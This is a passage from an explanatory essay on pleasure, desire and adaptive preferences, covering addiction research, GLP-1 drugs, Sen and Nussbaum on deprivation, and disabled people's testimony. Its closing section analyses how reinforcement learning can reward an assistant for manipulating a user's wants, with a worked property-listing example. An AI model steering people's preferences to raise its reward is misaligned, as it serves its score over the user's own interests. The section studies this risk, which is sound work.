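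Pleasure seems to depend on much smaller parts of the brain than wanting does. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes experiments in which researchers injected an opioid drug at many points in one region of the rat brain. In a spot of about one cubic millimetre, the drug tripled the rats' liking for sugar. At nearby points it had no effect on liking or even reduced it. But the rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever in the region they received the drug. Berridge suggests in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the fragility of the pleasure circuits may help explain why people have more intense desires than intense pleasures.

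### Addiction

Robinson and Berridge use this distinction to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and its cues, and this can last for years. They therefore want the drug more and more, whether or not they enjoy it more. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

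This explains behavior that pleasure and withdrawal do not. People often relapse months after their withdrawal symptoms have ended. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel, or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide some of the best human evidence. Some of these drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 percent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients also crave far more of their dopamine medication than their doctors prescribe, without liking it more than other patients do.

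In an extreme case, researchers made rats want something that hurt them. They stimulated part of the rats' brains whenever the animals came near a rod that gave electric shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after touching it once or twice, but these rats touched it again and again and climbed over a barrier to reach it. A hedonist would say that satisfying this desire is bad for the rat, while a desire theory that included every behavioural desire would imply that it benefits the rat.

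### How well the distinction holds in people

Tests on healthy people have given less clear results. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handle to earn chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm while sensors recorded tiny movements in their facial muscles. On a scale where 100 was a person's strongest squeeze, people on the placebo averaged 80 for the milk, compared with 75 on the dopamine blocker and 74 on the opioid blocker.

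Only the opioid blocker seemed to reduce smiling at rewards people liked, as the theory predicts, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (2021) also found no significant effect of a dopamine blocker on wanting or of an opioid blocker on liking. A single safe dose does far less than a toxin that destroys nearly all of a rat's dopamine, so these results don't refute the theory, but they give it little support.

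Music may be an exception to the claim that dopamine does not produce pleasure. According to *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, one experiment found that a drug that raises dopamine strengthened people's responses to music and a dopamine blocker weakened them. Opioids appear to matter too. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (2025) used brain scans to link the chills people get from music to the brain's opioid system. There is also a dispute about heroin and similar drugs. Some researchers argue that people can become addicted to them without the dopamine system, which Robinson and Berridge (2026) deny in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*

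The most important qualification comes from *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), which argues that we normally want things according to how rewarding they are, and that exceptions arise mostly when drugs, electrodes or illness interfere with the dopamine system. So we can't infer from addicts and rats that the woman would get little pleasure from a second bedroom. She has thought about it for months, and her reasons include her son.

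Her nightly habit of browsing property listings is a better candidate. Robinson and Berridge report that rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that always predicts it. Most listings disappoint her, but any of them could be the right flat, so she may feel a strong pull to keep looking even on evenings when she doesn't enjoy it. An assistant that helped her browse less could therefore make her evenings more pleasant without changing her wish for a bigger home. A trial of relationship-seeking AI has looked for a similar gap between wanting and enjoyment in people's attachment to chatbots.

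### Everyday desires

Most desires are unlike addiction. *Foods, Sex, and Drugs* (Hofmann, Diel and Seibel, 2018) reviews studies that prompted people during their day to report what they wanted, whether they acted on it and how they felt. When a desire did not conflict with the person's other goals, acting on it went with a large rise in mood, about 0.9 standard deviations. When it did conflict, as when a dieter wants cake, the rise was only 0.13.

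Giving in to temptation felt slightly good on average, but guilt and regret seem to have spoiled most of the pleasure. People who resisted didn't feel good either. Their mood was lower than that of people who didn't act on an unproblematic desire, probably because the conflict itself is unpleasant. A person who never felt the temptation would gain most.

Hofmann and colleagues also report that people with more self-control tend to be more satisfied with their lives, and they found no sign that this reverses at high levels of self-control. They suggest that avoiding temptations may work better than fighting them. They also point out that people can end a conflict between a desire and a goal by changing their goals or values. Someone who feels guilty about every slice of cake could learn to want less cake, or she could give up a diet she never needed.

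In a footnote, the psychologists ask whether a life without desire might be the happiest. They suspect that people feel better with an attainable, unproblematic desire than with no desire, and worse with a temptation. The studies can't test this directly, because they compare people who act on a desire with people who have one but don't act on it. People in a good mood may also be more likely to act on their desires.

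### Training people to want less

Randomised trials can show what happens when someone deliberately weakens a desire. *Mindfulness-Oriented Recovery Enhancement vs Supportive Group Therapy* (2022), by Eric Garland and colleagues, is one of the larger mindfulness trials. It included 250 adults with chronic pain who were misusing prescribed opioids. Half were assigned to eight weekly sessions of mindfulness training and the rest to ordinary group therapy. Among those still taking part nine months later, 45 percent of the mindfulness group had stopped misusing opioids, compared with 24 percent of the therapy group. The mindfulness group also reported less craving and less emotional distress.

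Only 158 people were still providing this information after nine months, so the difference could be misleading if people who relapsed were more likely to drop out of one group than the other. The training also taught people both to notice a craving without acting on it and to savour ordinary pleasures such as a sunset or a friend's company. A hedonist would expect the combination to help, but the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from wanting less and how much from enjoying more.

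Attempts to reduce materialism, the desire for money and possessions, have been smaller. In *Changes in materialism, changes in psychological well-being* (2014), Tim Kasser and colleagues describe an experiment with fewer than a hundred American adolescents, some of whom attended sessions about spending, saving and sharing. Among those who started out highly materialistic, the sessions reduced materialism, and self-esteem rose over the following months compared with a control group. Kasser and colleagues also found that adults who became less materialistic over periods of six months to twelve years tended to report greater well-being.

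This evidence is the closest to the woman's case, because the sessions targeted a broad want for more things rather than a craving for a drug, but it is weak. Self-esteem is not the same as pleasure, the benefit appeared only in part of a small sample, and adolescents who have just attended a course on materialism know which answers the researchers hope for. The adults may have come to care less about money because their lives were going better.

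### Drugs that quieten craving

Millions of people now take GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which reduce the desire to eat. The drugs imitate a gut hormone and were developed to treat diabetes and obesity. Patients reported thinking about food less, and some said they had lost interest in alcohol.

Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, tested this on 108 people in Denmark who had obesity and wanted treatment for their drinking. For 26 weeks, half received weekly semaglutide injections and half a placebo, and all could have talking therapy. Craving scores, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo. Participants had been drinking heavily on about 17 days out of 30, and semaglutide reduced this by about four days more than the placebo did.

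For a hedonist, the most relevant results are about how people felt. Semaglutide improved psychological health somewhat more than the placebo did, but it didn't improve overall quality of life any more. One reason may be nausea, which affected 57 percent of people on the drug and 7 percent of those on the placebo. People on semaglutide also lost about 11 kilograms on average, compared with about 2 on the placebo, so feeling better may have had little to do with craving less. Although all the participants wore blindfolds and headphones during the injections, many could probably guess their group from the nausea and weight loss.

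Other trials have had mixed results. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) reviews a trial of semaglutide tablets that failed on its main measure, the craving people felt when researchers showed them alcohol in a laboratory. But the tablets did reduce craving in daily life and the number of heavy drinking days. In an earlier trial, a similar drug, exenatide, did not reduce heavy drinking overall. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* (2026) also includes a trial in which people taking dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, drank about 29 percent less per week than those on a placebo.

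The evidence on food comes from many more people. *The effectiveness of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists (GLP-1RAs) on binge eating* (2026) combined 25 randomised trials with 8,069 participants and found that the drugs moderately reduced binge eating. Some effects on craving may not last, even while people keep taking the drug. In a two-year study described in *Precision obesity medicine* (2025), semaglutide gave people better control over several kinds of food craving, but their craving for sweets had returned by week 104.

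Nobody knows whether the effect on drinking outlasts the treatment. AJMC (2026), a medical news site, notes that Klausen and colleagues collected no drinking data after the trial ended, and Singh and Das find no randomised trial showing lasting protection after people stop treatment. If the desire comes back, people would have to stay on the treatment to keep wanting less.

### Does the pleasure go too?

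A drug that reduced "wanting" and left "liking" alone would be close to ideal for a hedonist, but some patients say GLP-1 drugs have reduced both. The Daily Herald describes people who stopped enjoying things after starting treatment. It quotes the obesity researcher Daniel Drucker, who suggests the drugs may reduce activity in brain regions associated with pleasure. A manufacturer told the newspaper it had no data to share on anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure in things one used to enjoy.

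Trials have measured depression more often, and on average the results are reassuring. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor activation and mental health* (2026) reports that GLP-1 drugs moderately reduced depressive symptoms in randomised trials of people with obesity or diabetes. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2026) reports that in a combined analysis of several large semaglutide trials, 2.8 percent of people taking the drug had depressive symptoms serious enough to need a clinical assessment, compared with 4.1 percent of those on a placebo.

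The same article describes a patient who became depressed on semaglutide, and again after restarting it. This is better evidence than a single episode, because an unrelated cause would have to coincide with the drug both times. Reports to American regulators also link semaglutide to depression more often than expected, but they are weak evidence of cause, since people who take a famous drug may be more likely to report problems. *Beyond Weight Loss* (2025) finds conflicting results across other studies of mood. Mood could improve on average while a minority became much worse, and a scale that measures sadness could miss someone who isn't sad but no longer looks forward to anything.

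Rimonabant, an older drug that also reduced appetite, shows that the danger is real. It was withdrawn from the market because of serious psychiatric side effects. It blocked cannabinoid receptors, and in animals, stimulating those receptors in the brain's pleasure spots increases liking. The drug may therefore have reduced pleasure as well as appetite, though the animal findings don't prove this.

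GLP-1 drugs don't seem to reduce every kind of motivation. *Semaglutide and Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026), by Hartej Gill and colleagues, describes a 16-week trial with 72 depressed people who were overweight or obese. Participants chose between an easy task with a small, certain reward and a harder task with a larger, uncertain one. HealthDay's *Semaglutide may improve motivation with major depressive disorder* (2026) reports that those on semaglutide became more willing to work hard as the expected reward rose. If the drug simply reduced "wanting", they should have become less willing.

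*Computational phenotyping of effort-based decision-making in type-2 diabetes on and off semaglutide* (2026) found no difference on a similar task between people with diabetes who took semaglutide and those who didn't. That study did not assign the drug at random, and the people taking it seemed to have more advanced disease. Still, neither result suggests that people who lose a craving for food or drink stop caring about rewards in general.

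### When people want too little

The rats without dopamine could still enjoy sugar, but only if someone put it in their mouths. Left to feed themselves, they would have starved. A person who has lost much of her motivation may have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose she gets 5 units of pleasure from each dinner with friends and used to go to ten a month. If she now goes to two because she rarely feels motivated to accept invitations, her monthly pleasure from dinners falls from 50 units to 10, even though she enjoys each one as much as before.

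Depression may often work like this. *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* (2025) cites many studies in which depressed people's pleasure in the moment was relatively well preserved while their motivation was impaired. Poor motivation, along with related problems such as fatigue, predicts a lower quality of life. For many people with anhedonia, the problem may be looking forward to things and making the effort to get them, even though the word suggests a loss of pleasure.

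*Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (2026) asked people to rate how much they wanted and liked food before and while eating it. Those with more severe anhedonia wanted the food less beforehand, and the difference narrowed once they had it. The study did not find a significant link between anhedonia and liking. But the estimates for wanting and liking before the meal were almost the same size (−0.40 and −0.36 per point on the anhedonia scale), and the liking estimate just missed significance. So the study is stronger evidence that anticipation is impaired than that liking is unaffected.

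Wanting can also make experiences better. Berridge notes that hunger makes people and animals like food more, as well as want it more. People also often enjoy working towards a goal. In *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being* (2015), Hannes Klug and Günter Maier combined 85 studies and found a correlation of about 0.4 between successfully pursuing goals and well-being. The link was stronger for making progress than for reaching the goal. Cheerful people probably make more progress, so the correlation overstates the effect, but it suggests that g in the earlier formula is often positive.

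If the woman spends her weekends cheerfully sketching floor plans and visiting new districts with her son, talking her out of wanting a bigger home would take away those weekends, and she would need something else to do. If she spends them lying on the sofa comparing herself with her sister, she would lose much less. The same desire could be good for her in the first case and bad in the second, so a hedonist assistant would have to find out which case applies.

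### Changing feelings directly

Giving people what they want and changing what they want are both indirect ways of making them feel better. If welfare is pleasure, producing pleasure directly would be more efficient, if that ever becomes possible. Hedonism seems to imply that we should then do so.

People may use a device constantly and hate to give it up without finding it pleasant. In research on wanting, rats kept going back to a rod that shocked them. A designer who judged success by how often people used the device might build something closer to an addiction than to happiness. Zinke's preference adjustment machine has a related problem, because it could make people passionately want the number of fish in the Amazon to be even without making them enjoy anything more.

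Even if the pleasure is real, it may not be all that matters. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life. He argued that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone in the tank is "an indeterminate blob". If we are right to refuse, something other than how our lives feel matters to us.

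One hedonist reply is that people refuse for other reasons. They may fear that the machine will break down, or prefer the life they are used to. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to say whether they would want to leave. If they cared above all about reality, nearly all of them should have wanted to leave, but 46 percent chose to stay. When he asked others to imagine that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 percent chose to stay.

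These results show that familiarity and comfort affect people's answers, but not that only pleasure matters, because more than half of the first group were willing to give up the only life they knew for an unknown but real one.

A hedonist can also deny that refusing the machine is evidence about welfare. People want many things that aren't good for them, and the research on addiction shows that they can strongly want things they don't enjoy. A father might refuse to plug in because his children need him, which is admirable but doesn't mean that refusing is better for *him*. This reply is strong against an argument that infers what benefits people directly from what they choose. It is weaker against an argument that relies on people's considered judgments about the machine, because those are not much like a craving set off by the sight of a drink.

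The objection is also harder to answer if nobody has to choose. Two men's lives might feel exactly the same from the inside, even though one has a wife and friends who love him and the other has a wife and friends who only pretend to. The deceived man never finds out. A hedonist must say their lives are equally good for them. Fear of machines and attachment to the familiar can't explain why most people would disagree, since there is no machine and neither man makes a decision. The hedonist has to say either that we can't help picturing the deceived man finding out, or that our intuition is wrong.

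### Deep Utopia

Nick Bostrom considers a gentler version of the same possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a future in which technology has solved all practical problems and people can choose their moods, tastes and desires as easily as they choose clothes. Much of what people now do to feel better would become unnecessary, such as exercising to be cheerful or getting a promotion to feel proud.

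Bostrom thinks that a life of immense, lasting delight could be very good even if it had little else in it. Part of his point is that we shouldn't judge such a life by how interesting it would be to read about. But he also asks what people would have left to do. He distinguishes boredom, a feeling that people could remove from their minds, from boringness, which would remain even if someone spent a thousand years fascinated by the same trivial task. A hedonist would object only to the boredom.

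He suggests that people could give themselves artificial purposes. A golfer, for example, wants to get a ball into a hole using only clubs, although carrying it there would be easier. If people could edit their desires, they could make themselves strongly want to achieve something by their own efforts. A machine couldn't do this for them, because doing it themselves would be part of what they wanted. Someone with every material good would then have reasons to practise and plan again.

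This shapes preferences by adding wants, which is odd advice if wanting is a burden. A hedonist would approve only if the striving were more pleasant than the alternative. It isn't clear that it would be if people could set their mood directly, since they could feel the golfer's satisfaction without playing golf.

The opposite danger is that permanent bliss would leave people as passive as the rats. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed avoiding this by keeping the ups and downs that guide behaviour but moving the whole range upwards. A mood that now varies between −5 and 5 might instead vary between 5 and 15. People would still prefer good days to bad ones and have a reason to avoid a hot stove, but their worst days would be as pleasant as their best days are now. Nobody knows whether brains could work this way. If they could, the woman could go on wanting and looking for a bigger home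 without the wanting ever making her unhappy.

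## When is wanting less a sign of deprivation?

A calm person who wants little may have made peace with her life, or she may have learned not to hope for anything better. These cases are hard to distinguish under theories that count only pain and frustration as bad, because she need not be suffering or wanting something she lacks in either case. The difference matters most for people who have very little and seldom complain.

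### The fox and the grapes

In a fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Elster (1983) took this fox as his model of an adaptive preference, a preference that has shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can get. In the chapter *Sour grapes*, Elster uses the fox to argue against utilitarianism. The fox loses no satisfaction by going without the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

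Elster objects that the fox's desire adjusts to his options through a process he neither notices nor controls. People can also change their desires on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. A fox who admitted that the grapes were ripe and tried to acquire a taste for blackberries would be planning his character, much as Stoics and Buddhists do. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whom Elster quotes, remarked that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

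Elster later thought he had been too enthusiastic in an earlier book about character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own desires. People can't reach some states by trying. An insomniac who tries hard to sleep stays awake, and someone who tries every evening not to want a house may end up spending those evenings thinking about houses.

He also argues that a utilitarian would have no guidance if preferences were fully adaptive, meaning that people came to prefer whatever they got. Suppose a village council is deciding whether to build a clinic. If it does, the villagers will be glad of the clinic, and if it doesn't, they will be just as glad of the lower taxes, so the council can't use their satisfaction to choose.

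The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagrees with Elster, as Jessica Begon explains in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015). Nussbaum thinks that whether a preference is defective depends on what people end up preferring, not on how they came to prefer it. Many children dream of being the best opera singer or basketball player in the world. Most give up the dream without ever deciding to, and it is often good that they do. So a desire can fade unnoticed without leaving a defective preference behind.

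### The widows of Bengal

The economist Amartya Sen argues that people in lasting poverty learn to want little. They can't spend their whole lives grieving over what they will never have, so they take pleasure in small things and limit their desires to what seems possible. A welfare measure based on how satisfied they say they are will therefore miss much of their deprivation.

Begon recounts a survey of widows and widowers in India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. The widows had higher rates of malnutrition and related illness. Yet only 2.5 percent of them described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 percent of the widowers. With equal numbers of each, a health service that relied on these answers would have treated about nineteen widowers for every widow.

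The survey asked people about their health, though, not about what they wanted. The widows may have judged their health by a lower standard than the men did, much as people rescale their happiness scores. They may have wanted better health but seen no point in saying so, or they may have stopped wanting it. All three explanations support Sen's warning about measures of satisfaction, but only the last is a problem for desire theory. In the other two, the widows had an unsatisfied desire for better health that the survey didn't detect.

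Nussbaum holds that everyone is entitled to certain central capabilities, whether or not they feel the lack of them. These are real opportunities to do and be what a flourishing human life requires, and they include opportunities for nourishment, health, bodily integrity, practical reason and emotional attachment. In Andhra Pradesh, India, she spoke with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

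Nussbaum thinks we approve of the preferences that educational programmes encourage because we already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good, not just because the programmes make people better informed. Discussing educational videos for Indian women, she points out that nobody would call it progress if the videos taught women to hide in the house all day.

### Goods on a list

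An objective-list theorist makes a similar point about welfare. If friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, removing a friendless person's desire for friends still leaves them without that good.

Suppose Tom moves to a new city, makes no friends and feels lonely. An assistant could help him find a choir to join, or it could help him stop wanting company. Suppose the second plan works so well that he becomes as cheerful alone as he would have been with friends. A hedonist would judge the two outcomes equally good for him, and so would an antifrustrationist if neither left him with frustrated desires. On an objective list theory that counts friendship as a good, Tom still lacks that good, and he is less likely to gain it because he has stopped looking. The same applies to knowledge and to health, since a man who no longer minds his cough still has whatever is causing it.

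Nadia craves a limited-edition watch that costs four months' pay. If the craving disappears, she keeps the money and loses nothing on the list. Getting rid of it may even be better for her than buying the watch. But we would have to check whether the desire had other benefits. If she had made her closest friends while hunting for watches, she might lose those friendships when she lost interest in watches.

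Many wants are a mix of both. The woman in the two-room flat may want her son to have somewhere quiet to sleep, and she may also want to match her sister. If an assistant talked her out of both desires, her son would still sleep badly.

These verdicts depend entirely on what we put on the list, and Tom's case can't show that friendship belongs there. He doesn't want friends or miss them. Saying that he would want friends again if he spent a year with good ones appeals to informed desire, which a desire theorist can do too. Some defenders of lists appeal to human nature instead. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will agree, after reflection, on what a flourishing life requires.

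Nussbaum's method seems circular, as Begon notes. Her list is supposed to come from people's reliable preferences, but she counts a habitual preference as reliable only if it favours what is on the list, so a happy hermit's preference for living without friends would never count.

The cases from India don't prove that a list is correct, either. Malnutrition hurts, shortens lives and makes it harder for a mother to do what she wants for her children, so hedonists and desire theorists can also explain why it is bad. To test whether a good matters in itself, we need someone who lacks it and is no worse off in any other way. Tom is such a person, and he is much less obviously badly off than a starving widow.

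### In defence of adapting

Everyone's preferences adapt to some extent to what is available. People fall in love with someone they have met and train for jobs that exist. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He would separate good adaptations from bad ones by how the person judges them on reflection. By this test, a runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury and is glad she did has adapted well. The fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, might fail, since he would probably be embarrassed to learn why he thinks so.

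Reflective endorsement is a good test for the runner. It is a weaker test for a girl whose family has taught her from birth that women should eat last, because she may have learned to approve of wanting to eat last as well as to want it.

Dale Dorsey has called adaptive preferences a red herring. He doubts that being adaptive explains what is wrong with a preference. Two farmers might love village life equally, though one lived in three cities first and the other never had the money to leave. If village life is good for the one who travelled, it is hard to see why it would be less good for the other.

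But we have better evidence that village life suits the farmer who has tried something else than the one who hasn't. Begon similarly compares a nun who had other options with a woman in a patriarchal society. Both prefer to live without material comforts, but Begon would trust the nun's preference more as a guide to what people are owed.

Begon mainly argues that critics use "adaptive" in two senses. They may mean that a preference is a poor guide either to the person's own interests or to what she and others are entitled to. A preference can fail in one way without failing in the other.

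| Case | Poor guide to the person's interests? | Poor guide to entitlements? |
|---|---|---|
| A kidnap victim who no longer wants to be free | Yes | Yes |
| The fox who says the grapes are sour | Yes | No |
| A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat | No | Yes |
| A hungry person who wants food | No | No |

The widow may be quite rational. As the philosopher Serene Khader points out, she may care more about her children's health than her own, or expect them to look after her when she is old. But that is no reason to give her less food or medical care than a widower who complains more. When deciding what people are entitled to, Begon would disregard any preference that a person formed without having a minimum level of the central capabilities. People don't have to value a capability for their view to count, but they must have had the chance to use it. This largely avoids Nussbaum's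 circle, since the view of a woman who has had economic independence and rejects it still counts.

### Disabled people's testimony

Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they wouldn't choose not to be disabled. Critics who dismiss satisfaction as adaptation could dismiss this testimony too. Barnes (2009), in *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, argues that a disability is in no way a sub-optimal feature of a person, though it may be a harm in a restricted sense. She objects that Nussbaum's approach treats disabled people's preferences as a mere coping mechanism. In her view, we should distrust preferences that result from social wrongs, such as those of an abused wife, but not preferences about a person's own characteristics. Being gay can make a man's life harder in a hostile society, but that is no reason to doubt him when he says he is glad to be gay.

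Reynolds and Timpe, in *Disability and Social Epistemology*, describe how people regularly fail to give disabled people's testimony the weight it deserves. Without that testimony, outsiders can easily miss what a disabled life contains. Barnes quotes, and Begon repeats, a deafblind writer's account of a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life". The writer points out that people who depend on sight don't realise how many things can be felt.

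Many deaf people reject pity too, according to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Begon also quotes. They insist that sign language is as valuable as speech and that a good life doesn't need music, and they don't ask to be compensated for being deaf. A hearing person may find this hard to believe, but she has no experience of living as a deaf person.

Asking people to rate their lives wouldn't settle whether wanting less is a sign of deprivation, since people with spinal cord injuries seem to use a different standard after the accident. People may also be missing something even if they honestly say their lives are good. For example, a patient can say without contradiction that her life is good and that she would pay a lot to be cured.

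Begon replies to Barnes by dividing disabilities into those that society causes and those that it can't remove. Deaf people often lack education or work because schools and offices are organised for people who hear. If society removed these barriers, deaf people would have every central capability, since a dignified life doesn't require all five senses. So there is no reason to distrust their preference for a deaf life. But no change in attitudes would restore what chronic pain and severe paralysis take away. Begon would set aside the preferences of people with these conditions when drawing up the list of entitlements, without calling those preferences irrational.

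That reason for excluding someone is more respectful, but it still excludes her. A paralysed woman who used to walk has experienced both conditions, so she seems better placed to say how much mobility matters than someone who has always been able to walk. Begon's own requirement of experience should count in the woman's favour. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon accepts that distrusting disabled people wrongs a group that already has too little voice, and that taking every adapted preference at face value can hide injustice.

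### Who may call a preference defective?

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) argues that most of the poor women in this literature don't have defective preferences. One of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, who hauled bricks at a kiln in India for less pay than men got for lighter work. According to Nussbaum, she didn't protest or "waste time yearning for another way", and seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her. Baber replies that Jayamma had looked at what happened to women like herself and concluded, correctly, that protest would achieve nothing.

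For Baber, to prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it, given the relevant information. It doesn't require a craving. She ranks Jayamma's options like this:

1. a better job and no feelings of frustration;
2. her present job and no feelings of frustration;
3. her present job and feelings of frustration.

Jayamma settles for the job she has because she can't get a better one. She would still gladly take a better job, so her preference for one remains unsatisfied. A preference theorist can therefore say that she is badly off without calling her deluded. Similarly, Baber thinks that the women of Andhra Pradesh had preferred clean water all along and needed information from the programme about how to get it. She is right if they would gladly have used a new well the year before the programme began.

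Baber also uses this account to explain why improving someone's life is usually better than adjusting the person to it. As a dieter, Baber has trained herself not to crave cheese. But if a dairy invented a convincing low-calorie Stilton, she would buy it and be better off than she is now, eating greens without cravings. This is a good reply to the view that suppressing a craving is as good as satisfying it, but it doesn't answer Zinke's puzzle about the preference adjustment machine. The machine could make the dieter really prefer greens to Stilton, and then she would gain nothing from the dairy's invention.

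Khader is more willing than Baber to say that poverty can deform what people want. For Khader, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, and the person formed it in bad conditions and would probably give it up in better ones. But she doesn't let outsiders settle the matter alone. A development worker who suspects that a preference is adaptive must find out from the woman who holds it what she is giving up and what she gets in return.

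Khader also denies that people with such preferences lack autonomy. She argues that if aid workers thought so, they would end up encouraging people to abandon their whole system of values. A reviewer of her book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, calls this criticism misguided and blames it on an excessive sensitivity to reasonable, if painful, criticism of cultures. The reviewer has a point, since some customs teach girls not to think for themselves. Even so, an aid worker who starts by assuming that a particular woman doesn't think for herself may never learn that she had a good reason for her choice.

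Critics also object to Sen's questioning people's preferences at all. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, argues that Sen's discussion of adaptive preferences points towards a dangerous form of paternalism. Classical liberals usually treat people's choices as a reasonable guide to what they value. If an official can set those choices aside as adaptive, it isn't clear what would stop him from doing so whenever he disagrees with them.

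The main reply is that capabilities are opportunities, and people can decline an opportunity. A government that gives everyone access to enough food doesn't forbid anyone to fast. Begon adds that most capability theorists would not force people to use their capabilities, because doing so would either backfire or violate their autonomy. This reply works well when the new option doesn't replace something the recipients wanted, but less well when money is short. If villagers ask for a temple and the government builds a clinic, they can stay away from the clinic, but they still don't get their temple. The government has overruled them, and the clinic's defenders need to show that this was justified.

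### Contentment and resignation

Suppose the woman in the two-room flat tells her assistant that she no longer thinks about moving. She may have become content, or she may have given up hope of a bigger home. One way to find out is to make a bigger home possible. Suppose a flat with a second bedroom came up in her building for €60 more a month, which she could afford. If she took it right away, she had wanted more space all along and had only given up hope. If she would take it only for the same rent, she is probably fairly content where she is. Contented people can still accept improvements, so the most useful thing to learn is how much she would give up for one.

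The offer has to be believable. Someone who has been rejected for forty flats may turn down the forty-first without reading the offer letter, and a widow who has never seen a doctor may refuse treatment out of fear. Letting people try the alternative before they decide helps, as Begon's condition suggests.

Her reasons are also worth checking. If she says the larger flats are damp, and they aren't, she resembles the fox. If she says she would rather spend the money on trips with her son, she has found something she likes better. A person who has lost interest in one thing usually still cares about others, so it is a bad sign if she has also stopped wanting to see her friends. It is also a bad sign if someone else profits from her silence, as the kiln owner profited from Jayamma's.

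Some people would pass all of these checks and still lack something important. A widow might see a doctor, understand that she is anaemic, know that the treatment is free and safe, and calmly decline it. She would still be anaemic, even though she didn't decline out of resignation. Theories of welfare differ on how much worse that makes her life, but a clinic can respect her answer and keep the treatment available in case she changes her mind.

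## What does an AI system do when it can change the wants it is trained to satisfy?

If a clinic's funding depended on how satisfied its patients said they were, it would have little reason to treat one who calmly accepted her anaemia. Training can give an AI system a similar incentive.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and receives a number, called the reward, for the results. Training then makes actions followed by high rewards more likely. The reward might come from a click, a thumbs-up, or a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. If an action changes what a person wants and higher rewards follow, training makes that action more common, just as it would if the action had given them something they already wanted. This can happen even if nobody programs the system to influence people and the system has no intention of doing so.

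### Ten weeks of listings

Suppose an assistant sends the woman in the two-room flat one property listing a week for ten weeks, and scores 1 for each listing she likes. She wants a second bedroom but can afford few flats that have one, so she likes only half the listings, and the assistant scores 5 on average.

It could instead spend the first two weeks sending her small flats in the city centre, with enthusiastic notes about cafés and short commutes. She likes these only 20 percent of the time. By the third week, though, she has come to want a small central flat. There are plenty of those, so she likes 90 percent of the remaining listings. The assistant scores

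2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.9 = 7.6

Training on this score favours steering her. But the last eight listings are worth only 0.1 each by her original wants, so the same ten weeks are worth 2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.2. Steering her raises the measured score by 2.6 but lowers the value by her original wants by 3.8.

Steering scores lower at first, so it scores higher overall only if there is enough time to make up the loss. Over n weeks it scores 0.4 + 0.9(n − 2), compared with 0.5n for serving her present wants. Steering has the higher total when n is above 3.5, which means from the fourth week on.

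The woman may not be worse off. If she loves the city centre, a hedonist would say the change was good for her. But the assistant would score 7.6 whether or not it was good for her.

### A reward that depends on the person

The usual mathematical model of this kind of training is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the reward function is fixed. It adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

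In the woman's case, θ is either "wants a second bedroom" or "wants to live in the centre". A small central flat scores 0.1 under the first and 0.9 under the second, and the mathematics doesn't determine which score to include in the sum.

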